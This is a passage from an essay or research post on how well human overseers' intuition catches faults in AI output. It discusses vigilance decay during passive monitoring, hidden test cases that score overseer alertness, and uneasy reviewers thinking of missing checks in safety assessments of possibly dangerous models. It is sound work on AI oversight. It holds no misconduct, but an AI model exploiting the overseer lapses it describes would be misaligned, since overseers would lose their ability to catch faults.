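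An overseer's suspicion is useful only if someone can act on it. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers need the authority, skill and time to intervene, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI output quickly. They also warn that people are bad at staying alert during long periods of passive monitoring. An overseer who reads hundreds of good reports in a row may stop suspecting anything. Hidden test cases might help by giving the overseer something to find, and a falling detection rate would at least show that the overseer had become less alert.

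### Is intuition best where nobody needs it?

A machine could check most of the judgments near the top of the table. Tests find bugs, and a short experiment produces a score. If intuition needs clear outcomes to learn from, and clear outcomes also make automatic checks possible, then overseers will have good intuition mainly for judgments a machine could check instead. Kahneman and Klein's view that algorithms outperform people in highly predictable settings strengthens this objection.

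It is largely right, but outcomes that experts can learn from may still come too late for the decision at hand. Neonatal nurses learned from blood tests, and their intuition was valuable because it came before the results. An overseer may be in the same position with a training run that takes a month, or with an experiment that would take a colleague three days to repeat. Past cases eventually had answers, but the overseer has to decide now whether the run is worth continuing or the experiment worth checking.

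A large collection of past cases can also be used to train an AI model to make the same prediction, as Wen, Si and colleagues did with pairs of research ideas. Where such a model exists, the overseer's intuition is worth keeping only if it catches something the model misses. The same hidden cases can test this if the automatic checks are run first and the overseer is then scored on how many of the remaining faults they flag. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in hospitals, using signs of nurses' concern alongside clinical data.

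Someone also has to decide what to check. A test suite cannot find a fault that none of its tests cover, but an overseer who feels uneasy may think of the missing test. This is useful even if the unease is usually unfounded, because the new test shows whether the fault exists and can be reused.

None of this helps much with the judgments at the bottom of the table, for which overseers have neither trained intuition nor an automatic check. Unease about a safety assessment is still a reason to look for another test, since a delay usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous model. But nobody knows whether overseers feel uneasy more often about dangerous models than about safe ones, so a lack of unease should not be treated as evidence that a model is safe.
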